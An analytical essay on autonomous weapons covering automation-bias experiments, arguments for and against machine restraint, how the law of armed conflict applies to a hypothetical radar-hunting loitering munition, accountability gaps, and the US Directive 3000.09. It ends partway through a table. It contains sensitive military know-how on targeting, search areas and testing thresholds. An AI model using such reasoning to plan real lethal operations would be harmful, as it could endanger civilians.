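How well reviewers catch a machine's errors depends partly on how readily they give up their own judgment. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw a quick series of aerial images, each labeled as showing enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its label and had to say whether it showed enemies or civilians. After a robot gave its assessment, participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

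The robot's advice was random. When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their answers in nearly 60% of cases in the laboratory and in about two-thirds of cases online. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen.

A simple calculation shows how harmful this can be. Suppose that a person is right 70% of the time, that a random adviser disagrees half of the time, and that the person gives way in 60% of those disagreements. Without a disagreement, the person keeps the original answer. With one, the final answer is right if the person was right and held firm, or was wrong and switched:

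0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.58

Accuracy falls from 70% to 58% when people are given random advice. Real targeting software is better than random, so following it would often help. But people may follow it just as readily in conditions where it no longer works, such as fog or an unfamiliar town.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports a larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The results support Hawley's case for training Patriot crews for longer, because a short course might leave operators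 with just enough knowledge to be overconfident.

Most participants in the two experiments had no military training, and nobody was in danger. A trained analyst might be better at resisting bad advice, but an exhausted one with hundreds of targets to review might be worse.

Automation bias also cannot explain everything that reportedly happened at Minab. If CNN's sources are right, the software displayed correct warnings and senior officers overrode them. The crew of the Vincennes likewise had the airliner's correct altitude on their consoles but believed their colleagues instead. People can trust a machine too little as well as too much, and in both of these cases they made the choice that allowed the attack to go ahead.

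### The argument that machines could show more restraint

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave the best-known humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argued that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it does not have to shoot first when unsure. It has no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It can combine information from more sources than a soldier can, and it need not fall into the "scenario fulfillment" that the Navy's specialists suspected aboard the Vincennes. Arkin also thought a robot working beside soldiers could report their crimes.

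He supported this with a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted to mistreating them. Arkin's standard is therefore that robots should behave better than human soldiers, not perfectly. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block an attack unless it satisfied the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. He expected such robots to work alongside soldiers on narrow tasks such as clearing buildings, and did not want them to replace soldiers altogether.

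The need for self-protection can lower the threshold for attacking, because a soldier who waits may die. In the earlier example, a large enough danger lowered it from 90% to 50%. If only a replaceable robot is at risk, the threshold can go back to about 90%. The Kunar incident fits this argument. The soldiers there had come under attack every day for a week, and they fired on children because they expected another attack. A robot could have waited until somebody shot at it.

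The advantage disappears if the robot is guarding people, because they may die while it waits. Remotely piloted drones also have this advantage, because their crews are in no danger and don't have to fire first.

Experience with such drones suggests that physical safety does not reliably produce restraint. In the Uruzgan case, the crew of the drone watching the vehicles gave the ground troops more threatening descriptions than it had received from the image analysts. CNA also cites a study of Afghanistan in which drone attacks caused civilian-casualty incidents at ten times the rate of attacks by manned aircraft. It attributes this to a complicated chain of command and poor sharing of information. Forces had also adopted inadequate procedures because they trusted the drone's precision. CNA says the figure applied only to that time and place. People also made the decisions in those attacks,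 so the figure is weak evidence of how software would perform, but it does weaken the assumption that a safe distance is enough to produce restraint.

In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz challenge the value Arkin places on the absence of emotion. They argue that a lack of hatred does not prevent atrocities, since much organised killing has been methodical and detached. Soldiers who feel no emotion may commit fewer revenge killings, but they may also spare fewer people out of pity.

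Paul Scharre, another former Army Ranger, describes a case where that mattered in *Army of None* (2018). In 2004 his sniper team was hiding on a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan when a girl of about five or six walked around them with some goats. They realised she was scouting for the Taliban, and fighters arrived soon afterwards. Scharre believes the law would have allowed the team to shoot her because she was taking part in the fighting. When the soldiers later discussed what they could have done differently, nobody suggested shooting her.

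An ethical governor that enforced only the law and written orders might have permitted that attack. Programmers who heard this story would probably add a rule against shooting children, but restraint often concerns cases that nobody has thought to write a rule for. CNA makes a related point about early self-driving cars. In one study they were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash. They had obeyed the rules and were never at fault, but they lacked the caution that good drivers show when other people behave badly.

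### Whether the loss of human judgment matters in itself

Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if they made fewer mistakes. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller replies that this objection assumes a machine "decides" to kill as a person does. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), Schwarz and Renic respond that the objection doesn't need that assumption. They argue that the morally important change is that a machine would take over a role people had understood to depend on human judgment.

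This answers Heller's point but does not settle how much the loss matters. If an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as soldiers would on the same mission, opponents would have to explain to the families of the additional people soldiers would have killed why human judgment justified those deaths. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, philosophers whom CNA cites, see no moral dilemma if the weapons pose less risk to civilians than human combatants do and governments make that risk as low as is feasible. People who believe a person owes the victim a considered decision will disagree, and casualty figures could not resolve that disagreement.

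Arguments that software is not capable enough are easier to test, but they may not last. CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018) warned that any regulation based on current technology would struggle to keep up with its progress. If a machine became better than most soldiers at telling a playing child from one planting a bomb, Ramos's example would be much less persuasive. The example of the girl with the goats would remain as persuasive, because the soldiers had correctly understood what she was doing.

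Nobody has yet published the comparison needed to support Arkin's argument. CNA recommends measuring how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong target in similar missions. The comparison would also have to include weapons that use the same software under a person's control. Otherwise, researchers could credit autonomy with a benefit that came from better sensors.

### How human delay limits force

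Even an accurate weapon can increase the number of mistaken attacks if it makes attacking much faster. Suppose people carry out 200 attacks a day and 2% hit the wrong target, or 4 a day. If new software halves the error rate to 1% but allows 1,000 attacks a day, the number of wrong attacks rises to 10 a day. Arkin compares the conduct of a machine and a soldier in a single engagement, but leaves out how many engagements each makes possible.

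Human review limits that number because it is slow. If checking a target takes two hours, 1,000 targets need 2,000 hours of work, and fifty analysts working ten hours a day would take four days. If software reduced each check to three minutes, they could finish in an hour. Cooper said that the AI tools used against Iran could reduce processes that had taken hours or even days to seconds. This speed is a military advantage, but during those hours an analyst might have looked at a newer photograph or asked why a naval base had a playground.

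The 1,000 attacks in the first day of the Iran campaign averaged one every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared many of the targets beforehand, so nobody had to approve each one in that time. The pace would still have left little time between attacks to discover an error and correct the rest of the target list.

A slower campaign is not always less destructive. Rapid attacks may save lives overall if they end a war early, and a commander who waits may lose people to a preventable attack. Sailors on the Stark and soldiers at Dhahran died when defences did not fire in time. The case for delay is much stronger when the target is a building than when it is an approaching missile.

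Delay helps only if people use the time to question what they believe. At Uruzgan, people watched the vehicles by drone for about three and a half hours. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the occupants could pray, and ended up 12 kilometres from the American troops. The attack went ahead because the people watching treated the vehicles as hostile throughout and did not pass on the report of children. CNA recommends combining "tactical patience" with deliberate checks for unseen civilians and mistaken identity.

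A force can build such checks into its software. The system could remove any target from the active list if nobody has verified it in the past year, and require a named officer to restore it. The alerts reported before Minab were weaker, because commanders could ignore them and approve the attack.

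## Whether an attack without an operator can be lawful

Apart from the treaties on mines, the law of armed conflict has almost no rules written for weapons that select their own targets. The general rules on attack determine whether a force may use one. Because those rules apply to particular attacks in particular circumstances, they are easiest to understand when applied to a hypothetical mission.

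In a hypothetical case, a commander launches a loitering munition at 10:00. This is a drone that circles over an area until it detects a target and then dives into it, and this one homes in on the signals of air-defence radars. The enemy has three such radars somewhere in a rectangle of 20 square kilometres, and the commander wants to destroy one before friendly aircraft cross the area at 11:00. Most of the rectangle is farmland, with one village of 3,000 people. Jamming cuts off contact as soon as the munition arrives, and the munition searches for two hours. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) cites a real weapon of this kind, the Israeli Harpy NG, which can stay in the air for up to nine hours.

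Most of the relevant articles are in Additional Protocol I. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. Customary law still binds those six states, and includes distinction, proportionality and precautions in much the same terms.

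Lawyers disagree about when an attack by such a weapon begins. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. This makes sense, because nobody can apply the rules after that. But the commander must then judge at 10:00 everything the munition might strike anywhere in the rectangle until noon, allowing for foreseeable changes. A car at 50 kilometres an hour crosses a rectangle 5 kilometres long in six minutes, so the commander can learn little about the traffic at 11:30 from the traffic at 10:00.

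### Reviewing the weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state party to determine, when it develops or acquires a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Schmitt (2013) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that customary law also requires states outside the protocol to review a weapon before they use it, but does not require a review during development.

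Reviewers consider the weapon's normal use and leave commanders to judge whether particular attacks are proportionate. They check whether users can direct the weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects. A munition that recognises the signals of known military radars should pass. In the ICRC's view, a weapon fails if its users cannot understand or predict what it will strike, which could happen if its software kept learning after activation. An update that changes how the munition selects targets requires a new review.

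Before launch, the commander can check that the mission matches the conditions the reviewers approved. If the reviewers approved the munition for open country without civilian radars, a search beside an airport would need new legal advice. But the enemy may switch on a decoy or a new type of radar after launch, and the reviewers may not have considered how the munition would respond.

### Distinction and doubt

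Articles 48 to 52 set out the duty of distinction. The ICRC classes military radars as military objectives "by nature", along with tanks and warships, because their contribution to the fighting rarely changes. A civilian lorry carrying troops is a military objective only while the troops are using it. A list of radar signals that is correct at 10:00 will therefore probably still be correct at noon, but a list of lorries may not be.

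The commander also has to know what else could trigger the munition. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to attack a type of troop carrier in an area where civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it. Using the weapon there would be an indiscriminate attack, and so would using it without knowing what might trigger it. For the radar mission, staff can list the known transmitters in the rectangle, such as weather radars, and keep the munition away from any it might confuse with a target, but they cannot prevent someone from switching on another transmitter at 10:30.

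A genuine radar can also stop being a lawful target. Under Article 52, destroying it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". If friendly troops captured the radar at 10:50 and left it running, the munition could still attack it.

When there is doubt, Article 50 of the protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian. Article 52 requires an attacker to presume that an object normally used by civilians, such as a house or a school, is not serving a military purpose, though lawyers disagree about whether this second rule is customary law. Schmitt argues that doubt rules out an attack on a person only if it would make a reasonable attacker hesitate, considering the target's value, the danger to friendly forces and the chance of a later opportunity. He thinks software could in theory calculate the doubt, and operators could set the level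 at which the weapon holds fire. The ICRC replies that nobody can reduce judgements about a person's status to numbers.

Schmitt's approach is more workable for radars, because engineers can measure and compare their signals. Even then, the operator can only set a threshold for the software's score. Without test results from similar conditions, the commander does not know how much doubt that threshold allows.

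### Proportionality

Under the rule of proportionality, in Articles 51 and 57, the commander has to estimate the civilian harm before launch. Suppose the munition's warhead endangers everyone within 50 metres, an area of about 0.00785 square kilometres. The village covers one square kilometre, and the farmland has 50 people per square kilometre. The expected number of people in danger is then

0.00785 × 50 ≈ 0.4 in the farmland

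0.00785 × 3,000 ≈ 24 in the village

The average over the whole rectangle is about 1.6, but the commander cannot rely on it because, on the ICRC's reading, every foreseeable strike has to be proportionate, wherever the munition detects a radar. If endangering 24 people would be excessive, the commander must keep the munition from attacking in the village. A ban on attacks in the village and within 50 metres of its edge would remove only about 6% of the search area.

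The advantage is harder to estimate in advance because it depends on the air raid. The ICRC accepts that commanders may consider a strike on a radar as part of a larger attack on the enemy's air defences, provided the larger attack has definite limits. Destroying the radar at 10:00 would help protect the aircraft. If bad weather cancels the raid at 10:40, destroying it after that brings less advantage. Meanwhile, villagers may have moved into the fields. The launch remains lawful if the commander's expectations were reasonable, but they have to allow for changes the commander could foresee.

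Schmitt suggests that people could decide beforehand how much civilian harm is acceptable for a given type of target. The weapon would estimate the likely harm and hold fire if the estimate exceeded that limit. He accepted in 2013 that software was unlikely to assess military advantage well in the near future, so the limit would have to be very conservative. This method would not work for a munition that detects only radio signals, because it cannot estimate how many people are near the radar it is targeting.

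### Verifying the target and cancelling the attack

Article 57 requires attackers to verify the target and to choose weapons that spare civilians, but only as far as is feasible. Schmitt and the ICRC both define "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, considering humanitarian and military needs. For example, Schmitt thinks a force may have to send a surveillance drone first to narrow down the enemy's location, unless the drone would be in too much danger or is needed more elsewhere.

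Schmitt and the ICRC also come close to agreeing about the choice of weapon. According to Schmitt, a commander may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm, would be as likely to succeed and would not put its operator at significant risk. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a failure to take precautions that another available weapon would have made feasible. Both arguments favour a version of the munition that can receive an abort order by radio, if the commander has one and the radio would probably work despite the jamming.

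Article 57 requires "feasible" precautions, but a force can make a precaution impossible years before an attack through the weapons it buys. If the army never bought the version with the radio, the commander cannot choose it at 10:00. Nothing in Article 57 clearly prevents a force from limiting its options this way.

When several targets would bring a similar advantage, the article also requires the attacker to select the one likely to endanger civilians least. The munition attacks the first suitable radar it detects, even if another stands alone in a field. The commander can therefore comply only by limiting the search to places where any of the three radars would be an acceptable choice.

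The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is the hardest to reconcile with a loss of contact. Jensen points out that nobody can recall a shell after firing it, and the law has never prohibited artillery for that reason. But circumstances have much less time to change during a shell's 40-second flight than during the munition's two-hour search. A talk published by the IIHL (2021), a humanitarian law institute in San Remo, described precautions as a continuous duty that sometimes lasts through the attack itself and falls on those with the practical ability to act. A commander who has lost contact with the munition no longer has that ability.

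Jensen thinks an autonomous weapon must itself be able to cancel an attack, using information from outside or from its own sensors. Without a radio link, the munition would have only its sensors, which might show that the radar had stopped transmitting but not that villagers were sheltering beside it. The ICRC says a weapon that people cannot monitor and deactivate in time must destroy or disable itself once it no longer serves its purpose. A timer can do this at noon, but it will not respond when the raid is cancelled at 10:40.

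The two-hour mission is therefore hard to defend as planned. It would be much easier to defend if the commander excluded the village, checked for civilian transmitters, used a drone to locate the radars first, and ended the search when the aircraft had passed. Halving both the search area and the search time would cut the number of unexpected events to roughly a quarter on average, if such events are spread evenly.

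### If the targets are people

Suppose the munition searches the same rectangle for enemy soldiers. A soldier is normally a lawful target at any time, even when asleep, but can gain protection within seconds. Article 41 protects anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they have been captured, have surrendered, or are too wounded or sick to resist. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

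| Possible target | What makes it lawful to attack | What can end this | What a sensor might detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defence radar | Its military nature and the advantage of destroying it | Capture by friendly forces, or the end of the fighting | Usually nothing, if it goes on transmitting |
| Enemy soldier | Membership of the armed forces, except as a medic or chaplain | Capture, surrender or incapacity | Perhaps raised hands, or a body lying still |
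| Civilian who is fighting | Direct participation in hostilities | The end of that participation | Perhaps a weapon, but often not its purpose |

No treaty prescribes a single sign of surrender. Belgium and France are among the countries that treat a white flag as a surrender, while the ICRC lists Canada and the United States among those that treat it as a request to negotiate. A soldier who bends to put down a rifle may also look to a sensor like one preparing to fire it. Wounded soldiers are even harder to recognize, because an unconscious soldier gives no signal.

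Kevin Jon Heller (2025) thinks critics exaggerate these difficulties. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he argues that the law mostly depends on what people can see, since soldiers could not follow it if they had to read minds. On this view, a soldier who secretly wants to surrender remains a lawful target until he raises his hands or waves a white flag, which software could learn to recognise.

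This is a strong answer for clear gestures. Programmers could avoid the dispute over white flags by making the weapon hold fire whenever it detects one, though enemies would soon exploit that rule. The answer is weaker for the wounded, because a soldier lying still may be unconscious or may be aiming a rifle, and someone at the scene could learn more by waiting or calling out. Article 41 also protects people whom the attacker should have recognised as *hors de combat*, so a force cannot excuse itself simply by sending a weapon that cannot recognise them.

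Direct participation by civilians creates another problem because motive can matter. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell for personal gain remains protected from attack, but one who takes them for the enemy is a lawful target while he does so. The two thefts could look identical on camera. Heller accepts that some cases of participation need human judgement and gives the example of two boys playing with toy guns.

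Artillery crews may lawfully shell an enemy trench from 20 kilometres away, even though they cannot see soldiers surrendering either. But they have chosen a position that they believe the enemy is defending. A munition that searches for individuals over a wide area may strike a wounded man crawling away from the trench, whom no gunner would have aimed at. The danger grows if a force launches many such weapons and expects them to attack everyone they find. Article 40 prohibits denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. In a working paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2026) warned that anti-personnel autonomous weapons could lead to violations of this rule.

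The Bakhmut test, as Kokhanovskyy describes it, comes close to such a violation, though the account does not prove what the commander ordered. If the weapons could not avoid attacking a soldier who surrendered, the planners needed a good reason to believe that nobody there would try to surrender.

### Whether the law requires a human decision

Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe two readings of the law in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. One is that the law regulates effects, so a force may divide the work between people and machines as it likes if the effects are lawful. The other is that the law also requires people to make certain judgements. The paper finds no general answer in the law to how much human involvement is required.

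Schmitt, Jensen and Heller favour the first reading, as does the United States. Jensen quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, who said in 2019 that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". Britain told the UN talks that year that direct human involvement in every action might not be practical or desirable. Greece and Germany argued that the law does require some human control over selecting and attacking targets.

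The ICRC and many states think people must make the legal judgements. In 2022 seventy states emphasised "the necessity for human beings to exert appropriate control". But Heller (2023) points out in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the seventy included the United States and Britain, and that they disagreed about what such control requires.

The text supports part of each reading. Article 57 places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Jensen recounts that Switzerland and several other countries objected to the phrase during the 1970s negotiations because it might burden junior officers. The dispute was about rank, and everyone assumed that the duties fell on people, which favours the ICRC's reading. But a commander who launches the munition has decided on an attack, so the phrase does not require a new decision when the munition finds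 a radar.

Article 51 requires an attacker to direct each attack at "a specific military objective". The ICRC accepts that commanders can lawfully use autonomous weapons against military objectives by nature, under strict limits. It therefore does not require that somebody has already identified the object, which would make the radar munition unlawful in any circumstances. The word "specific" must still rule out some attacks, and Article 51 also prohibits bombardment that treats separate targets in a town as one, so a commander could not comply by calling everything military in a province the objective.

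Ney is right that the protocol never mentions human control. Its drafters did not expect a machine to make these judgements, so they had little reason to mention it. Jensen quotes the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who calls the law's focus on people a product of history that states could reconsider. This is a good argument for changing the law. It is weaker support for the claim that the law already permits a machine to decide whether civilian harm is excessive, because Article 57 gives that decision to the people planning the attack.

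Those people can still rely on others, and on software. Jensen describes Merel Ekelhof's example of an F-16 pilot who cannot see the target through bad weather. The pilot trusts the staff who approved the target, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance. Ekelhof concludes that human control is spread across an organisation. The example shows that the person who releases the weapon need not make every judgement, but it does not support leaving human judgement out, because the staff had examined that particular target.

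Critics such as Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, stress that people designed the law around human abilities and limits. Heller replies that a better test is whether a weapon can comply with the law at least as well as soldiers in the same situation, and that the state wanting to use it must prove this. His test is attractive as policy, but it differs from the legal one. Using a weapon more accurate than most soldiers would still be unlawful if the user ignored a feasible precaution, and using one less accurate than soldiers might be lawful on an empty stretch of sea.

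The most convincing reading of the law is that people must judge a limited attack before it begins but do not have to approve each target. Schmitt and the ICRC are closer on the radar mission than their general statements suggest, because both would require the commander to set limits on the weapon. They still disagree sharply about weapons that attack people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine using such weapons in a realistic battle without a significant risk of violations, while Schmitt would judge them case by case.

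### Who is responsible for an error

Suppose an autonomous munition destroys a weather station and kills two technicians. The state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces, and Article 91 of Additional Protocol I provides for compensation if they broke the law, without requiring proof that any individual intended to break it. But if the commander took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake, there may be no breach. A state can also pay without admitting legal liability, as the United States agreed to do in 1996 for the families of those killed on Iran Air 655.

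A criminal conviction also depends on what the accused intended and knew. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Under Article 30, a person must normally act with intent and knowledge. For the consequences of an act, this means wanting them or being aware that they will occur "in the ordinary course of events". Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it meant the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge.

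A commander who sincerely believed that the munition would hit only military radars would therefore probably not be guilty of killing the technicians, even if the belief was careless. Some other courts have applied a lower standard. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but that negligence was not.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, concludes that prosecution is unlikely when a weapon kills unforeseeably and out of sight. He cites the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, where the operators chose a type of object rather than a victim. This is a real gap in accountability, but it does not protect everyone who launches such a weapon. In the earlier example with 200 vehicles, half of the attacks hit civilian vehicles. A commander who knew this and launched the weapons anyway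 could hardly call the civilian deaths an honest error.

Lower error rates are harder to deal with. If each attack has an independent 2% chance of hitting civilians, the probability of at least one such error in 200 attacks is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

The commander can be almost certain that the campaign will kill civilians by mistake, even though the risk in each attack is only 2%. Criminal law normally deals with particular attacks, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that the commander knew a particular attack would kill civilians.

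Command responsibility does not easily close this gap. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders liable if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A subordinate must first commit a crime, which a munition cannot do. Schmitt gives two examples where the doctrine would work, and in both a person commits the underlying crime. In one, somebody programs a weapon to commit war crimes and the commander does nothing. In the other, an operator sends a weapon that cannot recognise civilians into an area where they are mixed with fighters.

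Honest errors by soldiers often go unpunished too, as they did aboard the Vincennes, but investigators there could question the crew and check the ship's tapes. A munition that explodes out of contact may leave no record of what it detected. Boulanin and colleagues consider a weapon's use lawful only if investigators can trace its effects back to the people responsible. The law professor Laura Dickinson, whom Jensen cites, recommends using administrative inquiries more often, since they can lead to discipline or changes in procedure without proof of criminal intent. Such inquiries would suit many errors by autonomous weapons, provided the force records the settings and the information available at launch.

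### When a lawful attack lacks restraint

A sensible commander might prevent even a correct and lawful strike. Suppose the aircraft cross the area at 11:00 and return safely by 11:40. At 11:45 local commanders on both sides agree to stop shooting at noon so that ambulances can collect the wounded. Ten minutes later the munition finds and destroys a radar in an empty field, killing the crew, and the enemy calls off the truce.

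The radar was a military objective, and it could have guided missiles the next day. No civilian was in danger, and the crew had not surrendered. The truce had not begun, and political damage does not count in the proportionality test. But the attack was worth less than the lives the ambulances could have saved. With a working link, the commander could have called the munition back at 11:45.

The commander could also have shown restraint at 10:00 by setting the search to end at 11:40, once the aircraft no longer needed protection. That would have saved the truce, even though nobody had proposed one at 10:00. If the commanders had agreed at 11:10 to stop shooting at 11:30, the shorter search would not have been enough. The commander would have needed a way to reach the munition, or an operator who could decide not to attack.

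## The US directive on autonomy in weapons

A commander can recall a munition, or set it to stop searching at a given time, only if its designers built in those functions. In the United States, the main rules for such design choices are in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Paul Scharre led the group that drafted it. Scharre (2023) notes in *Noteworthy* that the January 2023 revision was the first major one.

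The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is binding on the department's officials and commanders, unlike joint doctrine, which includes the principle of restraint but is advice. The directive does not mention restraint. It aims to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. This definition covers most erroneous engagements, but not the destruction of the radar just before the truce, because the commander had meant the munition to attack such radars. Still, some of the directive's rules do part of what restraint does for a soldier, by limiting when and where a machine may attack and sometimes requiring it to stop.

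The 2023 text may no longer be in force, so some of the rules described below may have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. In mid-August the Pentagon's public list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version with no changes. (The Pentagon has used "Department of War", or DoW, as a second name since September 2025.) It is unclear whether an update followed.

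### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let its commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule concerns what the design makes possible and does not require anyone to approve each engagement, though it is often mistaken for a requirement to keep a human in the loop. The glossary defines "operator" and "failure" but not "appropriate". "The use of force" can mean either the decision to launch a weapon or the decision to attack a particular vehicle.

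The rest of the directive confirms this reading. It sets up a special review to decide which autonomous weapons the department may develop and field, and there would be no such weapons to review if every engagement needed human approval. The United States takes a similar position at the UN talks in Geneva.

A commander who chose the type of target, the search area and the time limit might be exercising appropriate judgment, but one who launched a weapon without knowing what it might attack could hardly be. The law of armed conflict probably requires something close to those choices. Because the word "appropriate" is flexible, officials can demand closer control over a weapon that will fly over towns than over one that will search open sea, but they can also demand very little.

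### What designers and commanders have to do

The directive requires realistic testing of every autonomous weapon, including against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. Testers must retest software after changes, and the service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's operating environment that call for more tests. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it doesn't set those thresholds itself.

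Good evidence takes a lot of testing. In the earlier example with 200 vehicles, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.6% of civilian vehicles if wrong attacks were to fall to a tenth of the total. If the true rate were 0.6%, the chance of testing n vehicles without a false alarm would be 0.994ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.994 ≈ 498

Testers would therefore need to test the system on about 500 different civilian vehicles, without one error, to be reasonably confident that the error rate was below 0.6%. Filming the same lorry 500 times would not be enough. The result would apply only to the conditions of the test, so testing in snow might require another 500 vehicles.

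The weapon must complete its attacks within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. A drone cut off by jamming cannot get that input, so it must end the engagement. This duty comes closest to restraint of any in the directive, because it makes holding fire the default when the plan no longer works. But the weapon has to detect that it has broken a limit, and a drone that has mistaken one village for another may calculate that it is still inside its search area.

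Designers must also minimise the probability and consequences of failure. The directive defines failure broadly, to include human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. It defines "minimise" as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, and the glossary adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets". This is reasonable, since a weapon that never attacks is useless. But officials still have to decide how many errors are acceptable, and the definition does not require them to consider what a commander might gain by waiting.

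The controls must show trained operators which actions they have to perform and which the weapon will, report the weapon's status, and provide clear ways to switch functions on and off. The officer who ordered Patriot launchers to ready in 2003, without realising that the batteries were in automatic mode, needed this information. Commanders must use a weapon in keeping with its testing and approval, and with appropriate care under the law of war and the rules of engagement.

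Weapons that contain AI must also follow five ethical principles, which the department adopted in February 2020:

- **Responsible:** people exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology, and can audit its methods and data.
- **Reliable:** each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers those uses throughout its life.
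- **Governable:** the system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and it is possible to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The fourth principle fits the argument that no weapon has a single level of reliability. The fifth is hard to apply to a drone without a radio, because the wording does not make clear whether a person must be able to deactivate the drone or whether it can shut itself down instead. A drone that has mislabelled a tractor will not detect that its behaviour is unintended, so it will not shut itself down for that reason.

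### The senior review, its exemptions and the waiver

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military staff supports them. These approvals are in addition to the ordinary legal review.

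Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review.

| Exempt weapon | Example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected | A missile that homes in on a tank its operator picked out |
| Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or mass attacks, by attacking equipment | An air-defence battery in automatic mode |
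| Supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, by attacking equipment | A gun protecting a robotic boat |
| Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | A device that disables a vehicle's electronics |

Exempt weapons still need realistic testing and clear controls. The second exemption reflects the need for speed in air defence, but it covers the kind of weapon with the longest public record of shooting down the wrong aircraft. The directive does not apply at all to mines, cyber weapons or unarmed machines.

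Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on what the operator selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group but a model of tank does not, so a drone that searches a district for any tank of that model is autonomous. A missile that finds its target only after launch can count as semi-autonomous if its users follow procedures that make it very likely to find only the targets they chose.

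Under this test, an American version of the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia might not have needed the senior review. The drone's operators chose one petrol station, and the propane tanks there could count as a specific target group. Nobody could intervene after launch, but the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does not require the ability to intervene. The review therefore may not cover every weapon that flies its last kilometres without human control.

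The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, at the request of any of the officials who conduct it. The designers must still test the weapon, limit its time and area of operation, and allow for human judgment, but the senior officials no longer check that they have done so. A waiver is most likely in wartime, when the pressure to cut testing short is also greatest.

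### An imagined review of an anti-vehicle drone

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that hunts rocket launchers, which are sets of tubes mounted on six-wheeled lorries. Its crew sends it to a 6-by-5-kilometre rectangle of farmland, where it searches for 45 minutes without a radio link and dives on anything its software labels as a launcher. The drone needs the senior review because it searches for a type of vehicle and no one supervises it.

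Now suppose that the drone passes and later attacks five things it should have left alone.

| What the drone attacks | Review question most likely to prevent it | Why it may happen anyway |
|---|---|---|
| An inflatable launcher | Did the tests include likely enemy countermeasures? | The enemy built a better decoy after the tests |
| A well-drilling rig on the same model of lorry | Do the design and the plan for using the drone account for risks to non-targets? | Nobody on the project knew that farmers there used such rigs |
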